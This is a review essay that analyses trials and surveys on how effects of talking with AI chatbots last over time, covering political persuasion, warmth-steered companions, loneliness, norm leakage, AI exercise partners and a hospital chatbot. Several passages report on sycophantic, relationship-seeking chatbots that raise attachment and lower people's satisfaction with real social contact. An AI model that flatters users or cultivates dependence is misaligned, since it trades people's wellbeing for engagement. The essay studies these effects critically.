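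| Time since the conversation | Difference between AI and control groups (standard deviations) | Share of the immediate difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.42 | 100% |
| 1 week | 0.26 | 62% |
| 7 weeks | 0.14 | 33% |
| 18 weeks | 0.13 | 31% |

The last two differences are not statistically significant. The 18-week difference may also be slightly too low, since the published test result implies about 0.18. By then only 350 people were still answering.

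Sheen nevertheless concludes that the change persisted for 18 weeks, because people who had talked with the AI were still more favourable than before the conversation, averaging 4.27 on a nine-point scale, up from 3.95. The control group's average had barely moved, which is encouraging, but the test comparing the two groups could not rule out that the difference was due to chance.

The thesis also reports that after seven weeks only arguments in the form of stories still worked. This claim depends on which results just reached statistical significance. Stories had an effect of 0.22 standard deviations (p = 0.045), and arguments about the good of society had an effect of 0.19 (p = 0.08). A direct test found no difference between the types of argument.

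### Fast loss and a slow tail

The half-life formula from the first section allows a comparison of these studies. If an effect decays exponentially and a share R remains after a time t, its half-life is

h = −t × ln 2 / ln R

If 36 percent of an effect remains after one month and it decays at a constant rate, its half-life is 0.693 / 1.022 = 0.68 months. If 42 percent remains, the half-life is 0.80 months. At those rates, the share left after ten months would be 0.36¹⁰ or 0.42¹⁰, which is less than 0.02 percent. An effect of 12.9 points would have shrunk to about 0.002 points at most, but Hackenburg and colleagues measured 1.9 points.

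The mixture of delays in the study cannot explain this. If everyone had answered after only five months, between 0.6 and 1.3 percent would have remained, or at most 0.17 points, which is still below the lower end of the study's confidence interval.

The same calculation for other follow-ups shows a pattern:

| Study | Delay | Share retained | Half-life if decay were exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
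| Sheen | 1 week | 62% | 10 days |
| Coppock's survey experiments | about 10 days | about 50% | 10 days |
| *The Levers of Political Persuasion* | 1 month | 36–42% | 21–24 days |
| Sheen | 7 weeks | 33% | 31 days |
| Sheen | 18 weeks | 31% | 74 days |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, AI | about 10 months | 14% | 107 days |

The half-lives in the last column get longer as the delay increases. They would all be the same if these effects had decayed exponentially at the same rate. Half-lives lengthen like this when an effect shrinks quickly at first and slowly later, as the effect of political advertising did in the study by Hill and colleagues.

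More than one curve of this kind fits the results. The next table uses 39 percent after one month, which is the middle of the range for that month, and 14 percent after ten months.

| Possible course (percentage of the immediate effect left) | 1 month | 3 months | 10 months | 20 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it halves every 22 days | 39 | 6 | 0.01 | 0 |
| All of it halves every 107 days | 82 | 55 | 14 | 2 |
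| 86% halves every 17 days, 14% stays for good | 39 | 16 | 14 | 14 |
| 61% disappears within a month, the rest halves every 6 months | 39 | 31 | 14 | 4 |

Only the last two courses fit both results. They differ in whether any of the effect lasts for years. A follow-up at three months would help to distinguish them, because the remaining effect would be twice as large under one as under the other.

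The average effect can fall steeply and then level off even if no individual's opinion fades in two stages. This would happen if a conversation changed nine people's minds for two weeks and a tenth person's permanently.

In a second experiment, Sheen found that people who remembered the conversation more vividly had changed their attitudes more, but how accurately they remembered the argument was unrelated to the change. Lasting persuasion may therefore not depend on remembering the facts. The link with vividness is only a correlation, though, and people may remember a conversation vividly because it persuaded them.

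The comparison between one month and ten months is also loose, because the two studies had different participants, models and topics. In the later study, the debaters had picked proposals they thought they could argue well, and every AI persuader was told to rely on information. In the earlier one, the researchers assigned one of eight strategies at random. The later conversations were also longer, and some people discussed the same topic more than once, and repeated discussion may have had a more lasting effect than one conversation. If the later conversations were more memorable, well over 40 percent of their effect may have remained after a month, and the early loss would have been less steep than it appears in the table.

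Sheen's figures avoid this problem because they all come from the same group of people. They show the same pattern, but from the seventh week on they are too imprecise to rule out an effect of zero.

### Is a changed rating persuasion?

Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) think that all these experiments measure the wrong thing. In *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, they object that the field treats persuasion as a short-term change in attitude between two surveys. In communication research, persuasion is a process that unfolds over time and can include a lasting change of belief, different behaviour or new habits of looking for information.

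Wardle and colleagues also argue that a randomised trial cannot hold the treatment constant when the treatment is a conversation. In the conspiracy experiments, a one-paragraph instruction led the chatbot to produce 1.4 million words, and no two people read the same text. Participants also had different ideas of what they were talking to. Some dismissed the chatbot as naive or too trusting of official sources, and one was "sick of talking to a pile of wires and electrical impulses". Wardle and colleagues worry that such conversations may strengthen the beliefs of people who resist, and that averaging the results would hide this. They want researchers to read the transcripts, interview participants and follow them for longer.

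Belief fell by 20 percent on average, but some people may have become more convinced of their theory, and the transcripts show that some left angry.

The argument about randomised trials is less convincing. No two conversations with a canvasser are the same either, but a trial can still measure the average effect of a charity sending canvassers instead of nobody. It cannot show which part of the conversation caused the effect, though the transcripts would help with that. The conspiracy experiment that Wardle and colleagues base their criticism on also included a follow-up after two months.

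Hackenburg and colleagues argue that effects lasting for months are hard to explain if people in these experiments did not really change their minds, but only clicked carelessly or gave the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

This is right for careless answers, and the follow-up is hardly needed. People who click at random do so in every group, which makes a difference between groups harder to find rather than creating one.

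The follow-up is more useful for assessing demand effects. To please the researchers after ten months, people would have had to remember which side their chat partner had taken in a 14-minute chat, often one of several on different topics. Some may have remembered, but a real change of opinion is a more likely explanation for a lasting difference.

However, the reply covers only the part of the effect that lasted. Of the 12.9 points the AI gained at first, 11 had gone by the follow-up. Those 11 points may have been real changes of mind that people later reversed, or answers people gave because the AI had just spent a quarter of an hour arguing for them. Either would have disappeared by September, so the follow-up cannot show which they were.

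## One conversation compared with a month of daily conversations

The persuasion experiments followed people for months after one conversation, but many people talk with AI systems every day. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) had people talk with the same AI system every weekday for four weeks and measured how their reactions changed.

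### Adjusting a model's warmth

Kirk and colleagues varied how "relationship-seeking", or warm, a chatbot was. A warm chatbot in this sense jokes, displays emotion, claims to have had experiences of its own and shows a personal interest in the user.

The researchers made the chatbot friendly by changing the model's internal calculations rather than by giving it a written instruction, because users can undo an instruction over a month by asking for a different tone. In simulated tests, such requests moved instructed models by about four points on a ten-point scale of warmth.

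A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it represents the text as long lists of numbers. The researchers created another list of the same length, called a steering vector, and added it at layer 31 of Llama-3.1-70B, a model from Meta. If h stands for the model's own numbers and v for the steering vector, the altered numbers are

h′ = h + λv

where λ sets the strength. To find v, the researchers used about 16,000 examples that paired a warm reply with a cold one. They adjusted v until adding it made the warm replies more likely and subtracting it made the cold ones more likely. When simulated users asked the steered model for a different tone, its warmth moved by less than a quarter of a point.

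The trials used five versions of the model, with λ at −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. In a preliminary study, 297 people found that the replies seemed steadily warmer as λ rose and stayed about equally coherent. Scores on a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, also rose, from 37 percent at λ = −1.5 to 89 percent at λ = 1.5. Some of the effects attributed to warmth may therefore be due to sycophancy.

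In the main trial, 2,028 British adults signed up for conversations of five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one version of the model and to either emotional topics or debates about government policy. They also randomised whether the model had access to notes on earlier conversations. This access made little difference. In a second trial, 1,506 other people had a single session and answered a survey about a month later.

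Both trials randomly assigned people to talk with one of the versions, but neither randomised whether they talked once or for a month. People willing to commit to 20 conversations may differ from people who sign up for one, so differences between the two trials are weaker evidence than differences within them. The main results compare the two warm versions with the two cold ones, mostly on scales from 0 to 100.

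### Fading appeal and growing attachment

After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points.

The gap between ratings of the warm and cold versions narrowed over the month. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per session, or about 3.2 points in total, while ratings of the cold versions rose by 0.19 points per session, or about 3.6 in total. Kirk and colleagues describe this as habituation to warmth, but that explains only slightly less than half of the narrowing. The rest came from people growing to like the cold versions more.

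Attachment, by contrast, rose over the month. At the end of each week, people rated how sad they felt that the week's conversations were over. Those with a warm version scored 6.0 points higher on average than those with a cold one. Sadness rose by 1.9 points a week across all versions and somewhat faster for the warm ones, so the gap between warm and cold widened by roughly 2.7 points over the month. The evidence for this widening is much weaker (p = 0.045) than for the gap itself. Most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when the conversations were ending for good and the question therefore had a different meaning.

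The researchers also measured attachment through behaviour. At the end, they told people that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the AI or leave at once. Saying goodbye took extra time without extra pay, yet 44 percent of people did it after a month of conversations. After a single session the odds were half as high, which implies a rate of about 28 percent. The model's warmth made a difference only after a month. Goodbyes were then most common with a moderately warm version but also frequent with the coldest one, so the warm and cold versions did not differ on average.

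Meanwhile, people felt less and less understood by the AI, especially by the warm versions. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the way people with an addiction can go on wanting something they no longer enjoy. Over time, 23 percent of participants liked the AI less but felt sadder about losing it, though that share includes people whose ratings barely changed. The comparison between randomised groups is more informative. For every 23 people who talked with a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more showed this pattern.

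### Beliefs measured at different delays

After a month of conversations, people who had talked with a warm version believed more strongly that AI systems are conscious and have feelings, by 4.93 points. In the one-session trial, the difference was 0.88 points and not statistically significant. The effect on intentions to seek AI companionship in future was 5.83 points after a month and a non-significant 1.29 points in the one-session trial. Kirk and colleagues conclude that it takes repeated conversations to change what people believe about AI in general.

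That may be true, but the two trials asked these questions at different delays.

| Effect of warmth on belief in AI consciousness (points) | Right after the last conversation | About a month later |
|---|---|---|
| One session | Not measured | 0.88 |
| Twenty conversations | 4.93 | Not measured |

If a single session had immediately changed beliefs by the full 4.93 points, and 39 percent of this had remained after a month, as in the experiments on political persuasion, the survey would have found an effect of 1.9 points. The published p-value implies a confidence interval from about −1.2 to 2.9 points for the one-session effect. Because this interval includes 1.9, the results are compatible with daily repetition having no additional effect.

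The contrast in companionship intentions is also uncertain. The two effects differ by 4.5 points, with a rough interval from just below zero to 9.2. Surveying the one-session group on the day of its conversation, and the daily group a month after its last conversation, would have separated the effect of repetition from the effect of delay.

The evidence on engagement and sadness does not have this problem, because the researchers followed the same people from week to week. The evidence on goodbyes does not have it either, because people in both trials made that choice right after their last conversation.

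### Better moods without better health

People who discussed emotional topics rated their mood before and after each conversation. The warm versions improved mood by 2.5 points more than the cold ones, but this benefit shrank over the month.

At the end of the month, warmth had made no difference to emotional health, which covered depression, anxiety and general well-being (0.00 standard deviations, interval −0.05 to 0.05). Its effect on social health, which covered loneliness and contact with others, was 0.04 standard deviations (interval −0.02 to 0.10). These intervals are narrow enough to rule out anything but a very small benefit.

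However, they apply only to the difference between a warm chatbot and a cold one. Everyone in the main trial talked with an AI, so it cannot show whether a month of such conversations improves health. The nearest comparison is the one-session trial. Compared with people in that trial, those who had debated policy for a month had slightly better emotional health, while those who had talked about their feelings showed no change. Within the main trial, which assigned topics at random, the emotional group ended 0.06 standard deviations below the political one.

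*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a six-week trial of Flourish, an app designed to improve well-being, which people used on about three and a half days a week. Users and a control group started with similar levels of positive feelings, but users' levels were 0.23 standard deviations higher than the control group's in week 4 and 0.33 higher in week 6. A trial that ended after the first session would have missed this benefit.

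A one-session test of Kirk's chatbots would have overestimated how engaging warmth is, because the warm versions made their best impression at the start, before people had got used to the cold ones. It would have found little sadness about losing the AI, because people would not have had time to get attached. The improvement in mood was real, but a single session cannot show whether such moments improve someone's health. Beliefs about consciousness might have looked strongly affected if the researchers asked on the day, but unaffected if they asked a month later.

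People found the warm and cold versions equally helpful throughout the month, so one session would have been enough to compare their usefulness. Warmth made people see the AI as more of a friend and less of a tool, by 14.5 points, and that difference was already present by the end of the first week.

Each week, the participants also discussed with the AI whether to give part of a £5 bonus to charity. Kirk and colleagues plan to publish those results separately. The results could show whether the kind of persuasion Feng and colleagues tried for half an hour builds up or wears off over four weeks.

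### Four weekly conversations with nothing to compare them to

In spring 2025, the Talk2AI project at the University of Trento had 770 Italian adults talk with an AI model once a week for four weeks. Each person kept the same model, out of four, and the same topic, which was climate change, anxiety about mathematics or health misinformation.

After every session, people rated how firmly they held to their original arguments and how much their opinion had changed. They also divided an imaginary €100 between themselves and a charity. Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, report that ratings typically moved by only about ten points from one week to the next. They take this as a sign that people stuck to their first opinions despite repeatedly seeing the AI's arguments.

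The design cannot support that conclusion. Everyone talked with an AI, and the first rating came after the first conversation. A woman whose conviction fell from 80 to 65 during the first session and stayed there would report 65 four times. So would a man whose conviction was 65 all along, even though the AI changed only her mind. Because the researchers assigned the models at random, they can compare one model with another. To estimate the effect of talking with any of them, they would have needed a group that answered the same weekly questions without the conversations.

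The AI was also not trying very hard to persuade anyone. In *Talk2AI*, Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues (2026) explain that they instructed the models to point out fallacies in people's arguments and encouraged participants to challenge the AI in return. The published data also exclude anyone who did not complete all four sessions, so the 770 people are only 29 percent of the 2,644 who registered.

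The title's claim that AI persuades "only" susceptible people rests on a correlation. People who trusted AI more also said it had changed their opinion more. They may have been easier to persuade, or just more willing to say the AI had influenced them.

### Companions over three weeks and over a year

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, did include a group without AI. For 21 days, 183 people spent at least ten minutes a day either chatting with Replika, a companion chatbot, or playing word games. The games were a good active control because they took the same amount of time and also involved words on a screen.

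The researchers found no significant difference between the groups in social health or relationships. With only about 90 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed an effect of a quarter of a standard deviation. Participants who saw Replika as more humanlike reported a greater impact on their relationships, but the measure counted helpful and harmful impacts alike. The researchers had no control over how humanlike people found Replika, so other differences between people may explain the link.

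A trial that gives newcomers a chatbot for a few weeks cannot show how their use of it develops over a year. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Three quarters were still using it. People who had used it most intensively at the start were more likely to have continued, and a year later they also relied on it more for companionship and told it more about themselves.

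Users who were more engaged with their AI companions after a year also spent less time with other people in person and had lower well-being. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the chatbots were displacing human contact. But they measured all three in the same follow-up survey, so they had to assume which came first. Someone who has just moved to a new town may see fewer people, feel worse and chat more with Character.AI because of the move. The statistical link from chatbot use to well-being through reduced human contact was also tiny, at about 0.02 standard deviations.

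A survey that follows people over time can better show which change came first. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. Increased use of chatbots for company predicted more loneliness later, as measured by a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but using chatbots did not significantly predict a loss of connection. The researchers call their analyses exploratory and advise caution.

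These surveys cover a longer period than the trials and involve people who chose their companions themselves. They also suggest that loneliness leads some people to chatbots, which is a reason to distrust simple comparisons between users and non-users.

### Two weeks without AI

If AI use displaces human contact, people who stop using AI should see others more. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a trial from May to July 2026. The participants were 625 regular ChatGPT users, most of whom used it mainly for work and other practical tasks. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services for 14 days in one group and for one day in the other.

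During the two weeks, people in the 14-day group felt slightly less lonely than the control group (0.10 standard deviations) and reported more in-person contact. Some said they asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas when they would normally have asked the AI. Two weeks after the block ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations.

The second figure is larger, but the two are not directly comparable. The first averages several surveys taken during the two weeks, including early ones, while the second comes from a single later survey that only 442 people answered. The intervals implied by the p-values run from about 0.01 to 0.19 for the first figure and from about 0.03 to 0.30 for the second, so the effect may have grown, shrunk or stayed the same after the intervention ended.

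It is also unclear why the effect would last. People in the 14-day group still reported using AI less than the control group did, but among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, the two groups did not differ significantly in messages or time spent. Some participants may have reported the change they thought two weeks of abstinence should produce, and this demand effect could also have influenced their answers about loneliness. Or people may have returned to ChatGPT but kept up the contacts they had made during the two weeks.

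Uneven dropout adds to the uncertainty. By the end of the two weeks, 14 percent of the abstaining group and 26 percent of the control group had left. The abstainers had more reason to stay, because their bonus for complying was $80, compared with $5.71 for the controls. If the controls who left were less lonely than those who stayed, the trial would exaggerate the benefit of giving up AI.

Still, this is better evidence for displacement than the surveys, because the people who stopped were chosen at random. The benefit was larger for people who had been using ChatGPT for longer, but was unrelated to how much time they spent on it each day. A trial of new users would not have detected that difference.

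### Do habits learned with AI carry over to people?

AI could also change how people treat each other without reducing how often they meet. In *Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans* (2026), Gu, Chen and colleagues call this possibility norm leakage. Chatbots respond to a curt order as readily as to a polite request, and they seldom object to anything. Users may therefore get out of the habit of being polite and patient, even with other people. After a month of giving orders to a chatbot, Lena might stop saying "please" when she asks for her mug at the café.

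The best evidence for this comes from short experiments. Gu and colleagues describe one by Tey and colleagues, in which 1,261 people worked with the same GPT-4 model. Some believed it was an AI, and others believed it was a person called Alex. Those in the first group made more demands and afterwards judged a stranger's work 0.24 standard deviations more harshly. This comparison cannot show whether talking with an AI made people harsher or talking with "Alex" made them kinder.

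In economic games with 4,171 people, Harrell and Traeger found that participants cooperated less with humans after encountering uncooperative bots. So bad treatment by a machine can affect how people treat each other. But uncooperative bots are almost the opposite of the compliant assistants that Gu and colleagues worry about.

These effects appeared within a single session, and Gu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how long they last. They also cite a four-week trial in which heavier users of ChatGPT socialised less. According to *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), which draws on the same trial, the researchers assigned the topic and whether people typed or spoke, and asked everyone to chat for at least five minutes a day. Participants decided how much more to chat, so those with less company may have chatted more.

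*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a real test. Over three weeks, 1,364 Americans either had no conversations or had 12 conversations about personal dilemmas with an AI that agreed with them, stayed neutral or challenged them.

People with the agreeable AI ended up less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than people with the neutral one (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They spent as much time with others and felt about as well understood by them, and their intellectual humility did not change. Ibrahim and colleagues think an AI that makes people feel understood without effort raises the standard by which they judge their friends.

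That would be a change in expectations, which is part of what Gu and colleagues predict. The trial did not measure whether people had become ruder, more demanding or less helpful, so the central claim remains untested over weeks. Contact with other people may also limit such effects. A barista or a friend reacts to rudeness in ways a chatbot never does, and their reactions would keep reminding Lena that different rules apply to people. The Iraqi footballers who treated each other better only on the pitch suggest that people can keep the norms of one setting out of another.

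The Oxford Internet Institute's *The Social Effects of AI Interaction* describes a trial designed to study this kind of carryover, part of a project running from January to December 2026. Over several months, the researchers track how different uses of language models change what people expect of others and how they judge other people. They also examine whether chatbots presented as female affect beliefs about women. Most importantly for norm leakage, they plan to test whether such changes affect people's willingness to help or harm others. If people who used a compliant chatbot for months became less helpful than a comparison group, that would be much stronger evidence of norm leakage than a harsh judgement made a few minutes after a chat.

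## Exercise and medical tests after the AI is withdrawn

The two-week block took away AI tools that people already used for their own purposes. In *When Workout Buddies Are Virtual*, Silacci, Cherubini and colleagues (2026) instead gave people an AI walking partner designed to change their behaviour, then withdrew it and kept measuring.

### Three months with a partner, three months without

The researchers recruited 280 students at the University of Lausanne who were already at least moderately active and ready to do more. Everyone got a phone app with a goal of 10,000 steps a day. The researchers randomly assigned each student to walk alone, with another student or with one of two versions of Alex, an AI partner that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. One version looked like a cyborg and the other like a person in a hoodie with an "AI" logo.

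Partners could chat and see each other's progress toward the goal. If a student and Alex had not talked for a day, Alex messaged the student at one o'clock. Alex also reported its own steps, which the language model made up every hour to set the student a manageable challenge.

After a two-week baseline, students had their partners from late October 2024 to late January 2025. The researchers then switched off the app's social and interactive features and collected step counts from the phones for three more months. The published estimates imply these averages:

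| Average steps (standard deviations above or below the solo group's baseline) | Baseline | With partner | After withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.00 | −0.11 | 0.22 |
| Human partner | 0.10 | −0.05 | 0.27 |
| AI partner, cyborg | −0.12 | −0.33 | −0.02 |
| AI partner, human-looking | 0.07 | −0.14 | 0.09 |

The paper labels these estimates "unstandardized", which would mean they are in steps. But then the students who walked alone would have taken zero steps at baseline, so the units must be standard deviations. Students averaged 7,091 steps a day with a standard deviation of 5,773, so a difference of 0.28 could be about 1,600 steps a day. But weekly totals vary less than daily counts, and if the unit is the standard deviation of weekly totals, the same difference could be as small as about 600 steps a day.

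All four groups walked less while the partners were available and more after the researchers withdrew them. The season and the university timetable probably explain this, since the partner phase included the winter holidays and exams. Without the solo group, the study would have seemed to show that partners discouraged walking and that this effect reversed once they were withdrawn.

The changes between phases differed by group (a phase-by-condition interaction, p < 0.001). Students with human partners walked more than those with the cyborg, by 0.28 standard deviations during the partner phase and 0.30 afterwards. Both differences were statistically significant, and no other pair of groups differed significantly in any phase.

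The participants paired with humans were already 0.22 ahead at baseline, before anyone had a partner. The gap grew by only about 0.06 when the partners arrived, so human company does not explain most of the apparent advantage.

Neither AI group differed significantly from the solo group in how much it walked, but walking declined more in both AI groups. When the partners arrived, it fell by 0.10 standard deviations more among students with either version of Alex than among those who walked alone. After the withdrawal, the shortfall was 0.12 for the cyborg and 0.20 for the human-looking version. Silacci and colleagues list their prediction that partners would increase walking as "partially supported" because these differences from the solo group were significant, even though they were in the opposite direction to the prediction.

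Concluding that Alex made people walk less would be premature. The statistical model allowed for some students walking more than others, but apparently not for some students changing more than others between phases. Leaving out that variation makes estimates of change look more precise than they are. If individual changes varied by 0.3 standard deviations, the margin of error with about 32 students per group would be more than twice the published one. The difference of 0.20 would still be significant, but the difference of 0.10 would not.

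### What dropout does to the result

Only 128 of the 280 students supplied step counts for the full six months, a loss of 54 percent. Some left during exams or after the app malfunctioned, and others left after collecting the first payment at the end of the partner phase. The analysis covers only those 128, although 250 students supplied some data.

Random assignment therefore no longer guarantees comparable groups. The human pairs' lead at baseline may be due to chance, or it may have arisen because different kinds of people stayed in different groups. For example, if unfit students with a human partner found the comparison embarrassing and quit, the remaining human pairs would look fitter from the start.

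The trial was also small for its purpose. Silacci and colleagues calculated that 280 people would give it a 62 percent chance (a power of 0.62) of detecting a medium-to-large effect if one existed. Researchers usually aim for at least 80 percent. If Silacci and colleagues assumed that everyone would stay, the chance with 128 people falls to about a third, by a rough adjustment.

Despite the trial's low power, its estimates make a large lasting benefit unlikely among the students who stayed. After the withdrawal, students who had walked with the human-looking Alex were 0.13 standard deviations below the solo group (rough confidence interval −0.41 to 0.15), and those who had walked with the cyborg were 0.24 below (−0.50 to 0.02). The trial provides little evidence about the students who left. It also can't be used to calculate a retention ratio, because there was no initial benefit to retain.

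Students nevertheless reported a stronger working bond with Alex than with a human partner, rating it 4.0 to 4.5 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.5 to 2.7 for human partners. Alex always replied, while some human pairs never communicated at all. But this reliability did not necessarily make students want to match Alex's step counts. One student dismissed them as arbitrary because "there isn't a person walking in front of me". Human partners also scored higher on a questionnaire about the sense of being with someone, so the ratings did not favour the AI overall.

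### Videos of a fitter self

He, Ding and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result in *Does Personalized Nudging Wear Off?*. They used AI to put each participant's face on the body of a fitter person doing crunches or a wall-sit (holding a sitting position with one's back against a wall). Participants watched a 30-to-40-second clip before each exercise, then exercised until they were exhausted. A control group did the same exercises without the videos. The study followed 31 people for up to 28 days. Eighteen of them had already taken part in a one-week trial.

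The researchers measured improvement as a percentage of each person's performance on the first day. In the fourth week, people who watched the videos had improved by 31 percentage points more than the control group on wall-sits and 28 points more on crunches, up from about 18 and 15 points in the first week. The lead had clearly lasted, though its growth was not statistically significant.

The video group improved faster than the control group for about the first two weeks, so most of the difference between them built up early. In the last week, the two groups improved at roughly the same rate. Interest in the exercises peaked around days five to seven, and one participant lost interest because the videos were so repetitive.

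He and colleagues conclude that people got used to the videos but had by then internalised the ideal self the videos showed. The performance data fit other explanations equally well. People who train harder in the first fortnight get stronger, and that strength would keep them ahead even if they no longer cared about the videos. Gains from exercise also tend to slow as people approach their physical limits, so slower improvement does not necessarily mean they were getting used to the videos.

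The study also cannot show whether the effect would last without the videos, because participants were still watching them on day 28. The fourth-week lead might have disappeared the day after the videos stopped if each viewing had prompted a few more crunches that day, or lasted for months if people had gained strength or formed a habit. Stopping the videos on day 14 for a randomly chosen half of the group would have helped to distinguish between these possibilities.

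The result is also fragile. The researchers assigned people to groups according to their physical condition, apparently not at random, and only 15 of the 31 were still taking part at the end. Members of the control group who stayed had enjoyed the exercises more at the start than those who dropped out. He and colleagues reasonably argue that this would make the videos' advantage harder to detect, but with so few people remaining, a handful of keen exercisers could change the averages considerably.

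### Randomising every prompt

A different design, the micro-randomised trial, can measure habituation much more precisely while an intervention is running. In these trials, software repeatedly randomises whether to send each person a prompt. Klasnja, Hekler and colleagues proposed the design in *Micro-Randomized Trials* to help develop phone apps that offer support when it is most useful.

HeartSteps, an early example, was a 42-day attempt to get 37 adults to walk more. According to *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization*, a later paper that reuses the data, the app randomly sent or withheld an activity suggestion up to five times a day, about two and a half hours apart. It skipped times when a suggestion would have made no sense, such as when the person was already walking. A tracker counted steps.

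Each person could go through this random draw up to 210 times, giving as many as 7,770 draws in total. The researchers could then compare the 30 minutes after a prompt with the 30 minutes after a draw that produced none. Because the draws continued throughout the trial, they could make this comparison for any stretch of days. If the effect of a prompt changes steadily, its size on day d is

effect(d) = b₀ + b₁ × d

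where b₀ is the effect at the start and b₁ is the change per day. A negative b₁ means that prompts are losing their effect.

In HeartSteps, the effect of suggestions to walk faded over the six weeks of the trial. At the start, a suggestion added 271 steps in the next half hour, more than doubling the count. The average over the six weeks was only 59 extra steps, so the effect in the later weeks must have been smaller still. Suggestions to interrupt long periods of sitting had no detectable effect. *Daily motivational text messages to promote physical activity* describes a similar trial with 93 participants from a student population, in which daily messages may have increased steps but also became less effective over time.

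An intervention can keep working even as people respond less to each prompt. Suppose an app sometimes reminds Lena to bring her own mug to the café, and after a month she brings it every day, whether or not she is reminded. A micro-randomised trial would then find no difference between days with and without a reminder. This would suggest that the reminders had stopped working, when they had in fact succeeded completely. Similarly, households that received the home energy reports reacted less to each new letter while their total saving grew.

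To detect a change like Lena's, researchers need a separate group that never gets the prompts, which many micro-randomised trials lack. *Testing the Effects of App-Based Motivational Messages on Physical Activity*, a plan for a trial with heart patients, states that the trial has no control group for long-term outcomes and can only compare each patient's step totals in two phases. The successor to HeartSteps lasts a year, according to *Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health*, but everyone in it gets the app. It can show how the response to prompts changes over twelve months, but not whether people walk more that year than they would have without the app.

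### A chatbot before the doctor's appointment

The strongest hint that brief contact with AI can affect behaviour months later comes from *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study at a hospital in Sichuan, China. In June 2025, the researchers gave some patients a link to a medical chatbot when they booked an appointment online. Patients could describe their symptoms and ask questions before seeing the doctor, usually the next day. The link expired after the visit.

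The chatbot was more cautious about medicines than about diagnostic tests. It raised some caution in 70 percent of replies that mentioned ordinary medicines, 88 percent of those that mentioned antibiotics and 91 percent of those that mentioned traditional Chinese medicine. When it mentioned diagnostic tests, it recommended them without any caution 94.5 percent of the time. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to developers' fear of liability, since a bad drug recommendation can lead to a lawsuit while an unnecessary scan costs the developer nothing.

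The researchers randomly chose 117 of the 179 doctors who saw outpatients during the experiment. They offered patients the chatbot before a random half of the online appointments with these doctors. Patients of the other 62 doctors never got a link to the chatbot, so the researchers could test whether doctors who had seen patients prepared by it began to treat all their patients differently.

Patients who were offered the chatbot used it before only 17 percent of their visits. Across 11,666 visits, the offer still reduced the share that ended with a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from nearly 90 percent, and increased the share with a diagnostic test by 2.7 points, from about 22 percent. If the offer affected only patients who used the chatbot, the effect on them was about six times as large, or 16 points for tests. Total spending did not change detectably.

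In a survey that 13 percent of patients answered, those offered the chatbot were about 4 percentage points less likely to say they would fully follow the doctor's advice. Hospital records showed no difference in whether patients bought the medicines or completed the tests their doctors had ordered, so this is another case in which intentions and behaviour differed.

### No lasting change in the doctors

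During the experiment, doctors who saw patients with chatbot access treated their other patients the same way the remaining doctors did. When the experiment ended, the differences between the two groups disappeared immediately.

Doctors had little opportunity to learn anything, though. Half of the online appointments with the chosen doctors came with an offer of the chatbot, and patients used it for 17 percent of those, so only about one in twelve online appointments involved it. That share is far below the quarter of committed dissenters that overturned conventions in Centola's game. Chen and colleagues limit their conclusion to this rate of exposure. Doctors might well change if nearly all their patients arrived with AI advice.

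### More tests in the autumn

The researchers then looked up the same patients' visits from October to December, three to six months after the experiment. They grouped people by whether they had been offered the chatbot for their first visit during the experiment, so the later results should be compared with the immediate effects on first visits.

| Effect of offering the chatbot (percentage points) | First visit | 3 to 6 months later | Approximate 95% interval for the later effect |
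|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with a diagnostic test | +3.6 | +1.6 | −0.2 to 3.4 |
| Visits with a prescription | −3.7 | −0.3 | −1.9 to 1.3 |

About 44 percent of the effect on testing and 8 percent of the effect on prescribing remained. About 46 percent of patients had returned to the hospital, and the rates were similar in both groups. This makes it less likely that the difference in testing arose because different kinds of patients came back in each group.

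Chen and colleagues call this evidence suggestive, which is fair because the later effect on testing is significant only at the looser threshold of p < 0.10. If the chatbot had no lasting effects and the two outcomes were independent, at least one would still pass that threshold 19 percent of the time. The intervals also overlap too much to establish that the effect on testing lasted longer than the effect on prescribing. As much as half of the effect on prescribing may have remained.

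Chen and colleagues suggest two possible explanations for the effect on testing, if it is real. Patients may have gone on to consult other AI tools, or one exposure may have durably changed what they wanted and asked for.

If patients kept using AI, it would still have been influencing them, which would explain why the effect on testing might outlast the effect on prescribing. When the researchers put the patients' opening questions to six other models, all of them recommended tests without caution at least 92 percent of the time. Their advice on medicines varied much more, with 10 to 56 percent of mentions carrying no caution. Patients who switched to another tool would therefore have kept being told to get tested, but might have received fewer warnings about medicines.

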